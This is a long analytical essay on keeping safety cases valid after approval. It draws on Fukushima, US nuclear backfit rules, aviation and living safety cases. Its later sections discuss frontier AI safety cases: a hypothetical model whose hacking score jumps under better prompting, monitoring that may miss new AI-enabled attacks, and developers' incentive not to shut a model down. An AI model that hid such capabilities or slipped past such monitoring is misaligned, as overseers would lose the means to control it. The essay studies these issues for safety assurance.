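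The National Diet of Japan's commission (NAIIC) describes how officials behaved under these pressures. NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a station blackout, the complete loss of mains and backup power, and then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, began to update its nuclear emergency guidelines. It worried that new precautions would alarm residents who had so often heard that the plants were safe, and that this would feed opposition to a plan to use plutonium fuel. It was still reviewing the guidelines when the accident happened. NAIIC called the relationship between regulators and operators a typical case of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee.

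Officials face legal as well as reputational risk. Evacuees sued the state as well as TEPCO, arguing that the state should have forced the company to act. Under Japanese law, the operator must compensate victims of a nuclear accident whether or not it was at fault, but the state is liable only if it failed in its duty. According to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, high courts had ruled against the state in three of the four cases that reached the Supreme Court in 2022. The Supreme Court then cleared the state by three votes to one, on the ground that the accident would probably have happened even if officials had ordered defences based on the 2002 evaluation. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that the court dismissed appeals in nine more cases in January 2026, leaving TEPCO liable but not the state.

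A regulator also has a lot to lose by doing nothing. Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and replaced it with a new authority. But it did so only because the tsunami struck. By the 2008 figures, most officials could expect to retire long before that happened, whereas complaints about shutting the plant would have started the next day.

### Lawsuits and the reliability of the estimate

NAIIC found that when TEPCO heard of a tsunami risk, the company considered only whether the risk would stop existing reactors or weaken its position in court. It attributes the industry's lobbying from 2010 against stricter rules on severe accidents to the same two concerns. NAIIC mentions suits by anti-nuclear activists in particular. Such activists typically want a reactor to stop, so the fear of lawsuits may have been largely a fear of lost output.

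After the accident, courts had to decide whether the 2008 estimate was good enough to require action. In September 2019, in the only criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and the former vice president Ichiro Takekuro of negligence. *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the judges doubted whether the long-term evaluation was "objectively reliable". The High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*, and the Supreme Court made them final in March 2025.

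TEPCO's shareholders, who sued the executives on the company's behalf, had more success at first. They originally asked for 22 trillion yen. In July 2022, the District Court ordered four of the five defendants to pay 13 trillion yen and cleared the fifth, Akio Komori (Fortune, 2022).

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment. The court held that the experts' predictions were not "pressing data" requiring immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. The two courts considered much the same facts, and the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* identifies the reliability of the long-term evaluation as their main disagreement.

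The estimate's reliability depends on two steps. The government's evaluation indicated where an earthquake might happen and how strong it might be, and TEPCO's contractor used that to calculate a tsunami height. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) credits the government with a prediction of 15.6 metres, but according to Okuyama the height came from TEPCO's side. It is easier to believe that executives doubted a distant committee's forecast than a number their own engineers had adopted.

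The rulings weaken the claim that TEPCO's managers must have known the truth. The judges had no stake in keeping a reactor running, and several still doubted the evaluation. But a court needs stronger evidence to convict someone or order him to pay damages than an operator needs to fit doors. Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that the managers had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the civil engineers. The estimate was probably too uncertain to make failing to act on it a crime, but good enough to justify cheap precautions while the study went on.

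### How the law pushes both ways

Because liability depends on what people knew, the law can discourage them from finding out. If TEPCO had not commissioned the 2008 calculation, the plaintiffs would have had no 15.7 metre figure from the company's own files. The exhibits also included meeting notes, graphs of tsunami risk and engineers' emails, including one in which Sakai advised Kaneto on how to get a proposal through the company. A lawyer who reads such exhibits may well advise other companies to discuss their doubts by telephone to avoid creating a written record. NAIIC found that NISA had kept no record of what it told operators about their tsunami assumptions, and it criticised a system that let individuals leave no records in order to avoid responsibility.

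A company can also be liable for a danger it ought to have known about, even if nobody there looked into it. US courts can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn customers about a danger it discovers after a sale, and evidence that it knew and kept quiet can increase the damages.

Some American rules make reporting compulsory:

- Under 10 CFR Part 21, nuclear operators and their suppliers must evaluate a possible defect in safety equipment, normally within 60 days, and notify the regulator if it could create a substantial safety hazard. Directors who knowingly fail to notify face personal fines.
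- Under 14 CFR 21.3, the holder of a type certificate must report certain failures to the Federal Aviation Administration within 24 hours of determining that they have happened. The list includes a leak of flammable fluid where there is normally an ignition source, which is close to what happened on the Nimrod, although a British military aircraft fell outside the rule.

The deadlines limit how long a company can study a problem in private. But both rules work better for failures than for doubts. The aviation list includes a leaking pipe but not the discovery that an old test used the wrong weight. Part 21 deals with defects in equipment, and might not have covered a new estimate of the height of the sea. The aviation deadline also starts only when the company determines that a failure has happened, so a company that is slow to decide has longer to report.

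Federal Rule of Evidence 407 was written to remove one reason not to make safety improvements. If an American ferry takes on water, a passenger is hurt, and the company then raises the door sill, the passenger's lawyer cannot use the new sill to prove that the company was negligent or that the old design was defective.

The rule that keeps repairs out of evidence covers only changes made after the injury. If a company raises the sill on one ferry after a near miss, and a passenger is later hurt on its unmodified sister ship, the passenger's lawyer can point to the first ferry. If the company denies that a higher sill was feasible, the lawyer can also use a repair made after the injury to show that it was. Even where the rule excludes a repair, many US courts have let juries see the internal investigation that led to it, which for an accepted safety case is often the more damaging of the two.

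It is hard to say whether legal risk does more to make companies report doubts or to keep them quiet, because nobody can count doubts that were never written down. The evidence from Fukushima is mixed. TEPCO's civil engineers wrote down a good deal, so any fear of legal action did not silence them. But Japan is a weak test because plaintiffs there cannot use discovery, the American procedure for making an opponent hand over documents, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute. A fair test would compare how many defects companies in similar businesses reported, and how soon, before and after a change in disclosure law. A rise in reports alone would not be enough evidence, because companies might also be reporting more trivial defects to protect themselves.

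### Telling cost from biased reading

*Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations of the accident, found that they generally identified the same basic problems but explained them differently. NAIIC stressed the role of interests, while Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired the government's investigation, leaned towards biased reading of the evidence. Common Dreams (2012) quotes him as saying that TEPCO could not see the new findings because "people are blind to what they don't want to see".

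Hatamura's remark also shows how the two explanations can work together, since cost may be the reason people do not want to see. They still call for different remedies. Training managers to reason better will achieve nothing if they already believe the evidence and fear the consequences. In that case, somebody has to change who pays or take the decision away from them. If managers honestly disbelieve the evidence, a subsidy for repairs will do little until someone they trust persuades them.

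The best evidence is what people wrote privately before anything went wrong. A manager who denies a danger in public but accepts it in a private email has understood the evidence. Testimony given after an accident is much weaker evidence, because knowing of the danger would make the witness liable. Masao Yoshida, the head of the department, told the government's investigators that academics could say what they liked about a possible tsunami, but that this was not a proper basis for design. He may have believed this in 2008, but someone who had believed the tsunami estimate and set it aside would have had a strong reason to tell them the same thing.

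Comparing companies that had the same evidence but faced different costs would also help test this view. Japan Atomic Power knew of the same evaluation as TEPCO and took cheap precautions, which suggests that cost matters. But TEPCO could have taken similar precautions and did not, which suggests that it disbelieved the evaluation or feared the questions that would follow.

Okuyama thinks the main obstacle was the gap between the civil engineers and everyone else. Reactor specialists held most of the important jobs and knew little about tsunamis, and Yoshida described himself as "almost an amateur" on the subject. The civil engineers seem to have had only two chances to discuss the risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to senior people in the smoking room. In an organisation like this, an estimate can fail to change anything even when the people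 who understand it are neither biased nor afraid, because they never make the decision.

In the experiment suggested for biased reading, only one of two groups of engineers is told that the system already has approval. A small change would show whether engineers keep a case closed because they doubt the new evidence or because they fear the financial, reputational and legal consequences of reopening it. Before recommending anything, each engineer would privately estimate the chance of an accident and be paid for accuracy. If the group told about the approval gave lower estimates, acceptance would be distorting their reading of the evidence. If the estimates matched and only the recommendations differed, the engineers would be responding to the consequences of reopening the case.

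## The view that approvals should be hard to reopen

Many regulators, operators and investors think that reopening an accepted safety case should be difficult. They want what lawyers call finality, meaning that a decision stands unless somebody meets a set standard for reopening it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most explicit rule of this kind. In guidelines from 1990, the NRC accepted that imposing new requirements on existing plants is "an inherent part of the regulatory process", but required a formal review first to ensure "order, discipline, and predictability".

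### The case for finality

Investors care most about predictability. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 7% interest to build a reactor. Once it has spent the money, every year of delay costs another $700 million in interest, so a regulator who orders a late redesign can ruin the project. Lenders charge more for this risk or refuse to lend. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the American industry's list of proposals, therefore proposes strict criteria for any change that the NRC imposes during construction.

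Supporters of finality also point out that most alarming reports are false alarms, like the one from the ferry's broken heel gauge. If each report put the whole approval in doubt, people would probably file fewer of them. A deckhand is more likely to report water over the sill if he expects an inspection than if he expects the service to close. The fear of consequences that keeps cases closed can therefore also be a reason to make approvals hard to reopen.

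Reviews also use experts who could be working on other hazards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC held American plants to stricter standards. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), operators felt that the emphasis on prescriptive rules distracted them from significant safety problems. The NRC itself now has fewer experts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

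Finally, changes can introduce new faults. At Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, the builders added zirconium plates below the core late in the project, as a precaution in case fuel melted. In October 1966 a loose plate blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. A regulator who demands a quick improvement may get a change that nobody has analysed as carefully as the original design.

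### Why a sound case may still need a review

The point about noise is correct, but it supports less than people often think. Suppose a regulator has accepted a chemical plant's safety case, and experience suggests a 1% chance that such a case contains an error that would have prevented acceptance. The regulator then receives a type of report that is ten times more likely if the case contains such an error than if it doesn't.

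Suppose that 100 of 10,000 plants like this one have a wrong case, and that the report turns up at half of those and at 5% of the other 9,900. The regulator then receives 50 reports from plants with a wrong case and 495 from plants with a sound one. About 9% of the reports (50 of 545) come from plants with a wrong case, so an engineer who reads one is right to say that the case is probably fine.

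But suppose a review costs $5 million and would avert a $200 million loss if the case is wrong. The review is worth its cost whenever the chance that the case is wrong is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $200 million is $5 million. At 9%, it averts about $18 million on average, more than three times its cost. Before the report arrived, the average benefit was only $2 million, so the regulator was right not to order a review. A report a little over two and a half times as likely to appear if the case is wrong as if it is right would have been enough to justify one.

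If a regulator follows this reasoning, about 91 out of 100 such reports will lead to a review that confirms the case. The regulator will spend $500 million to avert about $1.8 billion of losses, but the managers of those 91 plants will each be able to say that their review was a waste of money.

Supporters of finality can dispute the numbers. If the experts on the review would otherwise have prevented $10 million of harm elsewhere, its real cost is $15 million and the threshold for reopening rises to 7.5%. If the review also has only a 50% chance of spotting a fault, the threshold is 15%, and the regulator should leave the case alone. If the chance that the case was wrong was one in a thousand before the report, the report raises it only to about 1%, so a thoroughly tested case deserves more protection than one that people merely trust. These are good arguments against particular reviews,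 but they depend on someone estimating these figures, and saying "we still believe the case" doesn't do that.

### How the US backfit rule works

American nuclear law sets a standard for changing an approved plant in 10 CFR 50.109, which the NRC has to work through in order. eCFR's *Backfitting*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the rule's text as of July 2026.

The first question is whether a proposed change is a backfit. A backfit alters a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation because of a new rule or a new interpretation by NRC staff of an old one. It must also come after a cut-off date, which for a plant with an operating licence is the day the NRC issued the licence. Because new interpretations count, staff cannot avoid the test by reading new duties into old wording.

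The NRC then checks for exceptions. It doesn't have to show that a change is worth its cost in any of these situations:

- The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the operator's own written commitments.
- The change is necessary to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety.
- The NRC is defining or redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

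Under the adequate-protection exception, the NRC must require the change. It has to document its reasons for using any exception, but in an emergency it can do so after acting. The operator can normally choose how to comply. The rule sharply separates adequate protection from everything else partly because of a lawsuit. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version because it could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version a year later.

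Any other backfit must substantially increase overall protection, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs to the plant in question. The NRC therefore cannot impose a $1 million measure that averts $3 million of harm on average if the gain in protection is too small to count as substantial.

The NRC bases its decision on nine factors, where it has information about them. They include the cost of shutting the plant during the work, the demands on NRC staff and the effect of extra complexity on safety. These factors closely match the arguments for finality. A senior official must approve the analysis, and the NRC may not delay other licensing decisions in the meantime.

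The test applies to requirements. A separate provision, 10 CFR 50.54(f), lets the NRC order an operator to supply information about its plant, under oath. The NRC generally only has to show that the possible safety significance justifies the work of answering. So the law already requires less justification for investigating a doubt than for ordering a change, as the chemical plant example suggests it should.

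### The rule in 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to rewrite its regulations. According to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had 18 months to issue the final rules, so the deadline is 23 November 2026. Two proposals affect finality.

The NRC issued the larger proposal on 1 July 2026. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* follows the order's instruction to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction is under way. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the NRC could no longer order a change to a certified design for the sake of "increased standardization". This is a modest step, since standardization is a separate reason for ordering changes from danger. The proposal would also let operators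 make more changes without prior approval. Restricting the regulator's power to change accepted designs while expanding the operator's suggests that the industry wants control over change at least as much as stability.

The same proposal is more cautious about site approvals. Developers can obtain an early site permit, which settles most questions about a location before they apply to build there. These permits now last up to 20 years. Under the proposal they would never expire, but the NRC would treat time-sensitive information, such as earthquake and flood data, as settled for only 20 years unless the holder updated it.

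*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the other proposal, released in September, would "update how the NRC establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities", which almost certainly means the backfit rule. The proposal would also revise the rules for reporting defects, so it could affect both how much evidence reaches the regulator and how the regulator uses it. The NRC has little time to finish it before the executive order's deadline of 23 November, because the public has 30 days to comment after publication. The existing backfit test applies until the NRC issues a final rule.

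### Older aircraft designs

Aviation protects old approvals in a different way. Under 14 CFR 21.101, a manufacturer that wants to change an approved aircraft design must in principle meet the standards in force when it applies. But it can use older standards if the change is not significant, for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer standards would be impractical or add little to safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 under an amended version of a type certificate from 1967.

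Supporters argue that if every modification had to meet all the current rules, manufacturers would keep building the old model without improvements. Old parts also have long service records, but a record from one aircraft may be a poor guide to how the part behaves in a later version with different engines and controls.

The protection applies only against newer standards. If the FAA finds that an aircraft already in service has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in others of the same design, it can order repairs or ground the fleet, however old the certificate is.

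### The 2019 decision on floods and earthquakes

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered every American nuclear plant to prepare for an event worse than it was designed for. Operators bought portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel if a plant lost power. In a separate letter, a formal demand for information, the NRC told operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. At many sites the new estimates exceeded the figures in the original design.

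NRC staff then drafted a permanent rule. Their December 2016 draft would have required operators to protect the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards, as the Commission had instructed for floods in 2015. On 24 January 2019 the Commission voted three to two to remove this requirement. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.155, requires reasonable protection only against floods and earthquakes as severe as those in each plant's original design.

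The majority, Chairman Kristine Svinicki and Commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright, accepted that the portable equipment was necessary for adequate protection, but not that every plant had to protect it against the new hazards. Because they did not consider this safeguard necessary for adequate protection, requiring it had to pass the cost test. They left the new hazard estimates to the plant-by-plant reviews already under way, after which the NRC could order changes at any site that needed them.

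Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented and wanted to keep the staff's requirement. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier, when seismology and hydrology were far less advanced, and not for the hazards that could actually occur at their sites.

The majority reasonably pointed out that sites differ. A new flood estimate might be a few centimetres above the old one at one plant and high enough to reach the emergency generators at another. Many operators had already checked their portable equipment against the new figures, so the rule would have changed less than it seemed to. The industry also keeps more equipment at two national depots, out of reach of a flood at any one plant.

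Even so, the dissenters were probably right about this requirement. The portable equipment exists for events that exceed the original design. If an operator protects it only up to the original design, a single large flood could disable both the plant's own cooling system and the equipment meant to replace it. The requirement would not have made anyone rebuild a reactor or the buildings around it, so the usual arguments about investment and new faults were weak. Many operators had already done the work, which also suggests that requiring it would have been cheap.

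The old hazard figures meet the test for lock-in, because an applicant for a new plant today would have to use modern methods. That alone doesn't make any plant dangerous, as many have safety margins well beyond their design figures. The 2019 vote also shows that finality did not stop the NRC from demanding and receiving the new estimates. It then had difficulty deciding what to require, in light of those estimates, of plants that already had a licence.

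### Who has to prove what

The main objection to finality is that it writes into law the shift in the burden of proof after acceptance, from the applicant having to prove safety to the doubter having to prove danger. The shift matters most for undercutting defeaters. If the harbour authority had to meet the backfit test before cutting the ferry's limit to 52 passengers, it would need to show a substantial gain in safety. It couldn't, because nobody has tested the ferry with more than 4,800 kg aboard, so the company would benefit from its own failure to test.

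In October 2015, NRC staff told Exelon that the Byron and Braidwood plants it operated in Illinois did not comply with the rules. The NRC had approved Exelon's analysis in 2001, but the staff now thought there was inadequate evidence for its assumption that certain safety valves would close again after water had passed through them. The staff used the compliance exception, which would have exempted them from the cost test, and Exelon appealed. In September 2016, the NRC's most senior official sided with Exelon, ruling that the staff were applying a new view of what the rules required, which the exception does not cover.

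Defenders of finality argue that if a doubt were enough to return the burden to the operator, anyone with a plausible doubt could stop a plant, and opponents of nuclear power could always find one. They add that the exceptions already protect the public, because an operator that has broken its commitments cannot use cost as a defence, and the NRC has to act when adequate protection is at stake. On this view, the Byron and Braidwood decision worked as intended, because an agency that approves an analysis and later simply changes its mind should have to justify the change.

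The reply works against the idea that any doubt should reopen a case, but it is less convincing when the doubt concerns something only the operator can check. Exelon could commission tests on its valves, and the ferry company can load more sandbags, far more easily than a regulator can estimate the danger from outside. It would be reasonable to require the regulator to show that a specific assumption has lost its support, and then to require the operator to restore that support by a deadline or accept a temporary limit. Investors would still have a predictable rule, because a vague worry could never put a licence at risk. The NRC's power to demand answers covers the first half of this arrangement. But if the answers show only that nobody knows whether the assumption holds, the backfit rule puts the burden back on the NRC.

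## The view that safety cases can be built to be revised

Several leading safety engineers, among them Tim Kelly, Ibrahim Habli, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, think that lock-in comes mainly from bad practice. They hold that a safety case should last as long as the system does, and that writing one only to win permission is a misuse. Kelly calls such a case "shelf-ware", a term Feakins and colleagues repeat. The remedy these engineers propose is the living safety case.

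*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes Kelly's two ways of producing a safety case. In the "historical" way, engineers finish the design and the tests, then write the argument. In the "integrated" way, they write a preliminary version once they know the requirements, an interim one after the first design work, and an operational one before the system enters service. Loba and colleagues, who work on automated vehicles, find that the historical way is still widespread in the car industry. But even in the integrated way, the safety case is complete when service begins, which leaves open what to do with evidence that arrives later.

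In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, slides for a meeting on software certification, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe the traditional view that if an argument needs updating after operation has begun, it was invalid from the start. An operator who thinks this way cannot revise a safety case without admitting that the regulator should never have accepted it, and TEPCO and its regulator went to great lengths to avoid such an admission. Revisions carry less blame when everyone expects them.

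### Revising one claim, step by step

Together, the proposals form a six-step procedure: record each assumption, attach an indicator and a limit to it, trace any breach to the claims that depend on it, take interim measures, revise the case, and have the revision accepted. Suppose the ferry company follows it for the claim that no water comes over the door sill. That claim rests on the trial, in which a full load in a 20-knot wind produced a heel of 7 degrees. The company fits an instrument to record the heel and, before the first sailing, writes this entry.

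| Item | Entry in the ferry's safety case |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The ferry still behaves as it did in the trial, so it heels no more than 7 degrees |
| Indicator | The greatest heel on each crossing |
| Limit | 8 degrees, which allows 1 degree for instrument error |
| Claims that depend on it | No water comes over the sill (fails at 12 degrees); the engine keeps drawing cooling water (fails at 10 degrees) |
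| Interim measure | The skipper cuts the wind limit from 20 knots to 12 the same day |
| Revision | The company proposes it, and the harbour authority has to accept it |

The company has set the limit at the point where its argument stops being true, several degrees before anyone is in danger.

In April the company fits a canopy over the deck to keep the rain off, and nobody thinks to tell the safety engineer. In October, with 60 passengers aboard and a 15-knot wind, the ferry heels 9 degrees. No water comes in, and the crew would probably forget the incident if it weren't for the entry. Because of it, the skipper lowers the wind limit that afternoon and the engineer starts tracing.

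Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, and the heel grows roughly in proportion to the force. A heel of 9 degrees at 15 knots therefore means about 16 degrees at 20 knots (9 × (20/15)²), which would flood the deck and starve the engine. At the interim limit of 12 knots the ferry should heel about 6 degrees, so the limit is strict enough. The engineer then finds the canopy. The company can remove it and repeat the trial, or keep it and accept a permanent limit of 13 knots, at which the heel is about 7 degrees again. Either way, the 12-knot limit stays until the harbour authority accepts the revision. The company loses fares every windy day, so it has a reason to hurry, whereas under an ordinary accepted case it would gain from delay.

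### Safety performance indicators

Engineers of automated vehicles use the term safety performance indicator (SPI) for a measurement with a limit that is attached to a claim in this way. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends SPIs. Suppose a developer claims that its car will stop for pedestrians at night. The developer could count how often the software loses track of a pedestrian it has already detected, and treat more than two losses per 10,000 kilometres as a breach. A breach would show the developer that the claim may be false before the car hits anyone. Collisions would be a much worse indicator, because they are rare and each one is the harm that the claim was supposed to rule out.

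Road traffic suits this approach because nobody can list everything a car will encounter. Loba and colleagues accept that automated vehicles will have incidents, and they require any process for writing the safety argument to include monitoring and updating after release. They illustrate their own process with an argument about how a vehicle responds when it leaves the conditions it was built for, such as certain types of road or weather.

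A safety performance indicator (SPI) would have exposed at least one false claim in the Nimrod safety case, the leak rate for fuel couplings. If someone had been assigned to compare the assumed rate with the repairs at Kinloss, the claim would have failed within a month, without anyone needing better judgment or more courage.

### How Assurance 2.0 keeps doubts on the record

Many doubts about a safety case are never measured. The method in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires the case's writers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and to record what they did about each one. They can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or knowingly accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2022) gives the example of a system that can survive two faults. A third fault remains possible,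 so somebody has to estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision in the case.

The method also keeps the burden of proof on the owner when a doubt is unsettled. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an argument that an AI model could not give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks. If a defeater holds, the claim it attacks becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim above it, up to the main one. The claim also stays unsupported if investigators can neither confirm nor refute the defeater, although a manager can still accept the risk in writing. The Nimrod safety case left so many hazards open or unclassified that its main claim would have been unsupported on the first page, where even someone who read no further would have found it hard to overlook.

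Bloomfield and Rushby also want writers to weigh evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One formula they like is (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and q the chance if it is false. A dry crossing on a calm day is almost certain whether or not the ferry is stable, so it scores about 0. If a stable ferry would pass the sandbag trial nine times in ten and an unstable one only once in ten, a pass scores 0.8. They don't recommend putting exact numbers on most evidence, because the main benefit comes from asking the question. They also suggest a "countercase", in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

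Precise numbers can mislead. Barrett and colleagues examined a small, seven-component part of the cyber argument and found that 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent. If confidence in just one component falls to 90%, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 86%. A rule that reopened a case whenever its calculated confidence fell below a threshold would be very sensitive to small changes in guesses about individual components.

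Recording a defeater helps later readers only if they can understand the entry. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out their reasons. They propose a standard card that records, among other things, who raised the doubt, why others accepted or dismissed it, and what event should prompt a new review. Suppose the ferry's card on the canopy read "dismissed because it will be taken down before the windy season". Anyone who saw the canopy still up in October would know the dismissal no longer held, even if the engineer who wrote the card had left.

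### Dynamic safety cases and frontier AI

The idea of updating a safety argument during operation predates its use in AI. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015), a four-page paper with an aviation example, proposed a safety case whose owner keeps testing the design assumptions against what happens in service. It set out a life cycle and listed what a formal version would need. Eight years later, Denney and colleagues still described extending the safety case to operational updates as ongoing work.

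*Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) concluded that developers still needed research on when and how to update a safety case after release. In December 2024, Carmen Cârlan and co-authors proposed an answer, the Dynamic Safety Case Management System. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as linking claims to live measurements through safety performance indicators and "checkable" safety arguments, so that software can do part of the revision. Cârlan and her co-authors demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model has no dangerous cyber capabilities.

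In a hypothetical case, a company claims that its model cannot help a beginner hack a bank, because the model solves only 12% of a set of hacking tasks, below the company's limit of 20%. Three months after release, a researcher finds a better way of prompting the model, and its score rises to 31%. The software marks the claim as broken, finds the other claims that relied on the same score, and sends the list to the safety team, which still has to decide what to do.

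Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline for such revisions, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. The developer supports it in four ways:

- A formal procedure controls each update and allows the developer to undo it.
- The new version does no worse on safety tests than the old one, to a statistically significant degree.
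- The SPIs stay within bounds that the developer declared beforehand.
- Records show who checked and approved the revised case.

The comparison with the previous version is the weak part. Suppose the old version gives 10 harmful answers to 1,000 test questions and the new one gives 12. That difference is too small to be statistically significant, so the update passes. If each of the next nine updates also adds two, the model gives 30 harmful answers after ten updates, three times as many as the original, though every update passed. Fixed bounds on the SPIs would catch the drift, but only if the developer doesn't reset them with every release.

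The focus on release that Feakins and colleagues criticise also weakens the safety arguments. As they read the AI literature, developers argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the tests are only one part of the argument. They want an AI safety case to justify the choice of training data and methods too, and their own outline covers the argument about each danger during development, at release and afterwards.

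This matters for reopening because a case made up mainly of test results gives an investigator little to trace. If someone discredits the tests, the whole argument fails, and nobody knows which decision to change. If the case also explains why the developer left certain biology papers in the training data, the investigator can revisit that decision. The criticism is less fair to Cârlan and her co-authors, whose whole proposal concerns revision over time, though it also starts from a template built around test results.

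### What people have tried

Parts of the procedure are routine, as with the operating rules on British nuclear sites. Fewer people have seriously tried the newer parts. By 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had used their ideas to train engineers and managers and in research projects with regulators and industry. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* describes a later NRC research project, HARDENS, that applied Assurance 2.0 to a reactor protection system, the equipment that shuts a reactor down. Companies can also obtain Clarissa, software for the method, according to SRI International.

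These trials tested how well people write a safety case, which is a different skill from reopening one after acceptance. The AI proposals are at an even earlier stage. Lee and colleagues tested a different pattern, which compares an AI system with the human process it replaces. In their test, an AI model replaced one of two officials who score bids for government contracts. Across 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the model and 3.0% with two humans. The test did not examine whether anyone can keep a case valid through a series of updates. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies of their own and left user studies for later.

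To settle whether living safety cases work, we would need a record of how many limits a group of operators crossed, how soon they took interim measures, and how often the regulator eventually amended the case. Without that record, the argument for living safety cases rests on the same kind of support that Habli and colleagues found for safety cases in general, "plausible, common-sense arguments".

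### Indicators chosen by the owner

Critics object that the company picks the indicators and the limits. The ferry company's 8-degree limit was poor, though it looked sensible. With the canopy fitted, the ferry would heel 4 degrees in a 10-knot wind, when the trial implied less than 2, but the limit wouldn't trip until the wind passed about 14 knots. A limit that compared each reading with the trial's prediction for that day's wind could have tripped in April, six months earlier. The company in this example made an honest mistake, but one that wanted to avoid reopening its safety case would have chosen the same limit.

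Supporters can answer that the regulator accepts the limits along with the rest of the case, and that outsiders can attack them first. Barrett and colleagues recommend challenge by the team itself, then by colleagues who did not write the case, then by third parties. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. The owner also has to commit to the limits before it knows the results, which makes bending them later easier to notice. This is an advantage over judging each piece of evidence as it arrives, provided that loosening a limit needs the same approval as changing a claim. This approach requires some extra paperwork, as with EDF Energy's approved operating rules.

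### Surprises

A limit only detects changes in what somebody chose to measure. Gohar and colleagues point out that existing systems for continuous assurance rely on triggers set in advance and cope badly when the context changes. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in the cyber argument, which relies on the developer detecting any new type of AI-enabled attack and taking the model offline within seven days. But nobody can be sure that monitoring will detect a kind of attack nobody has imagined, or estimate the risk of missing it. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that the system can withstand unexpected events.

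The objection is weaker when an indicator measures an effect. Nobody at the ferry company had listed canopies as a hazard, but the instrument detected the canopy's effect anyway because it measured heel. Measuring effects works less well for rare disasters. At Fukushima, a gauge in the sea would have shown nothing unusual until the afternoon of the accident. TEPCO could still have used its best current estimate of the highest tsunami as an indicator, with the height of the ground around the reactors as the limit. The contractor's calculation would then have exceeded that limit in spring 2008. Engineers would have argued about whether the figure counted as the best estimate, but an interim measure would have been in place while they did. For dangers that nobody has thought of at all, a living safety case also needs checks other than indicators, such as reviews at fixed intervals.

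### Updating the document without stopping the activity

The most serious objection is that software can revise a safety case without giving anyone the power to stop what the case describes. Lee and colleagues envisage a tool that updates the case automatically with each round of design or testing. If such a tool had maintained the ferry's case, it might have replaced "7 degrees" with "9 degrees", checked that 9 is less than 12, and marked the claim as supported. This would have removed the mismatch between the document and the ferry, which was the warning. Software can safely copy in new test results, but a person should decide whether the argument still holds.

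A correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it. One defeater in the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues studied is that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. This is plausible, though the 67% chance they got by asking 50 copies of a language model whether it holds deserves little weight. At TEPCO, the tsunami estimate reached the right manager, and a dashboard would only have shown him the same number.

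Supporters can reply that the ferry's entry specifies the interim measure and who imposes it, so the skipper does not have to win an argument in October. This works because the harbour authority accepted the entry as a condition of sailing. If only a company's own executives approve the document containing such an entry, they can waive it when it becomes expensive. Rules such as the update triggers in the EU's code of practice for AI can require a developer to revise its document, but restricting a model is a separate duty, and a living safety case does much less to ensure that the developer fulfils it.

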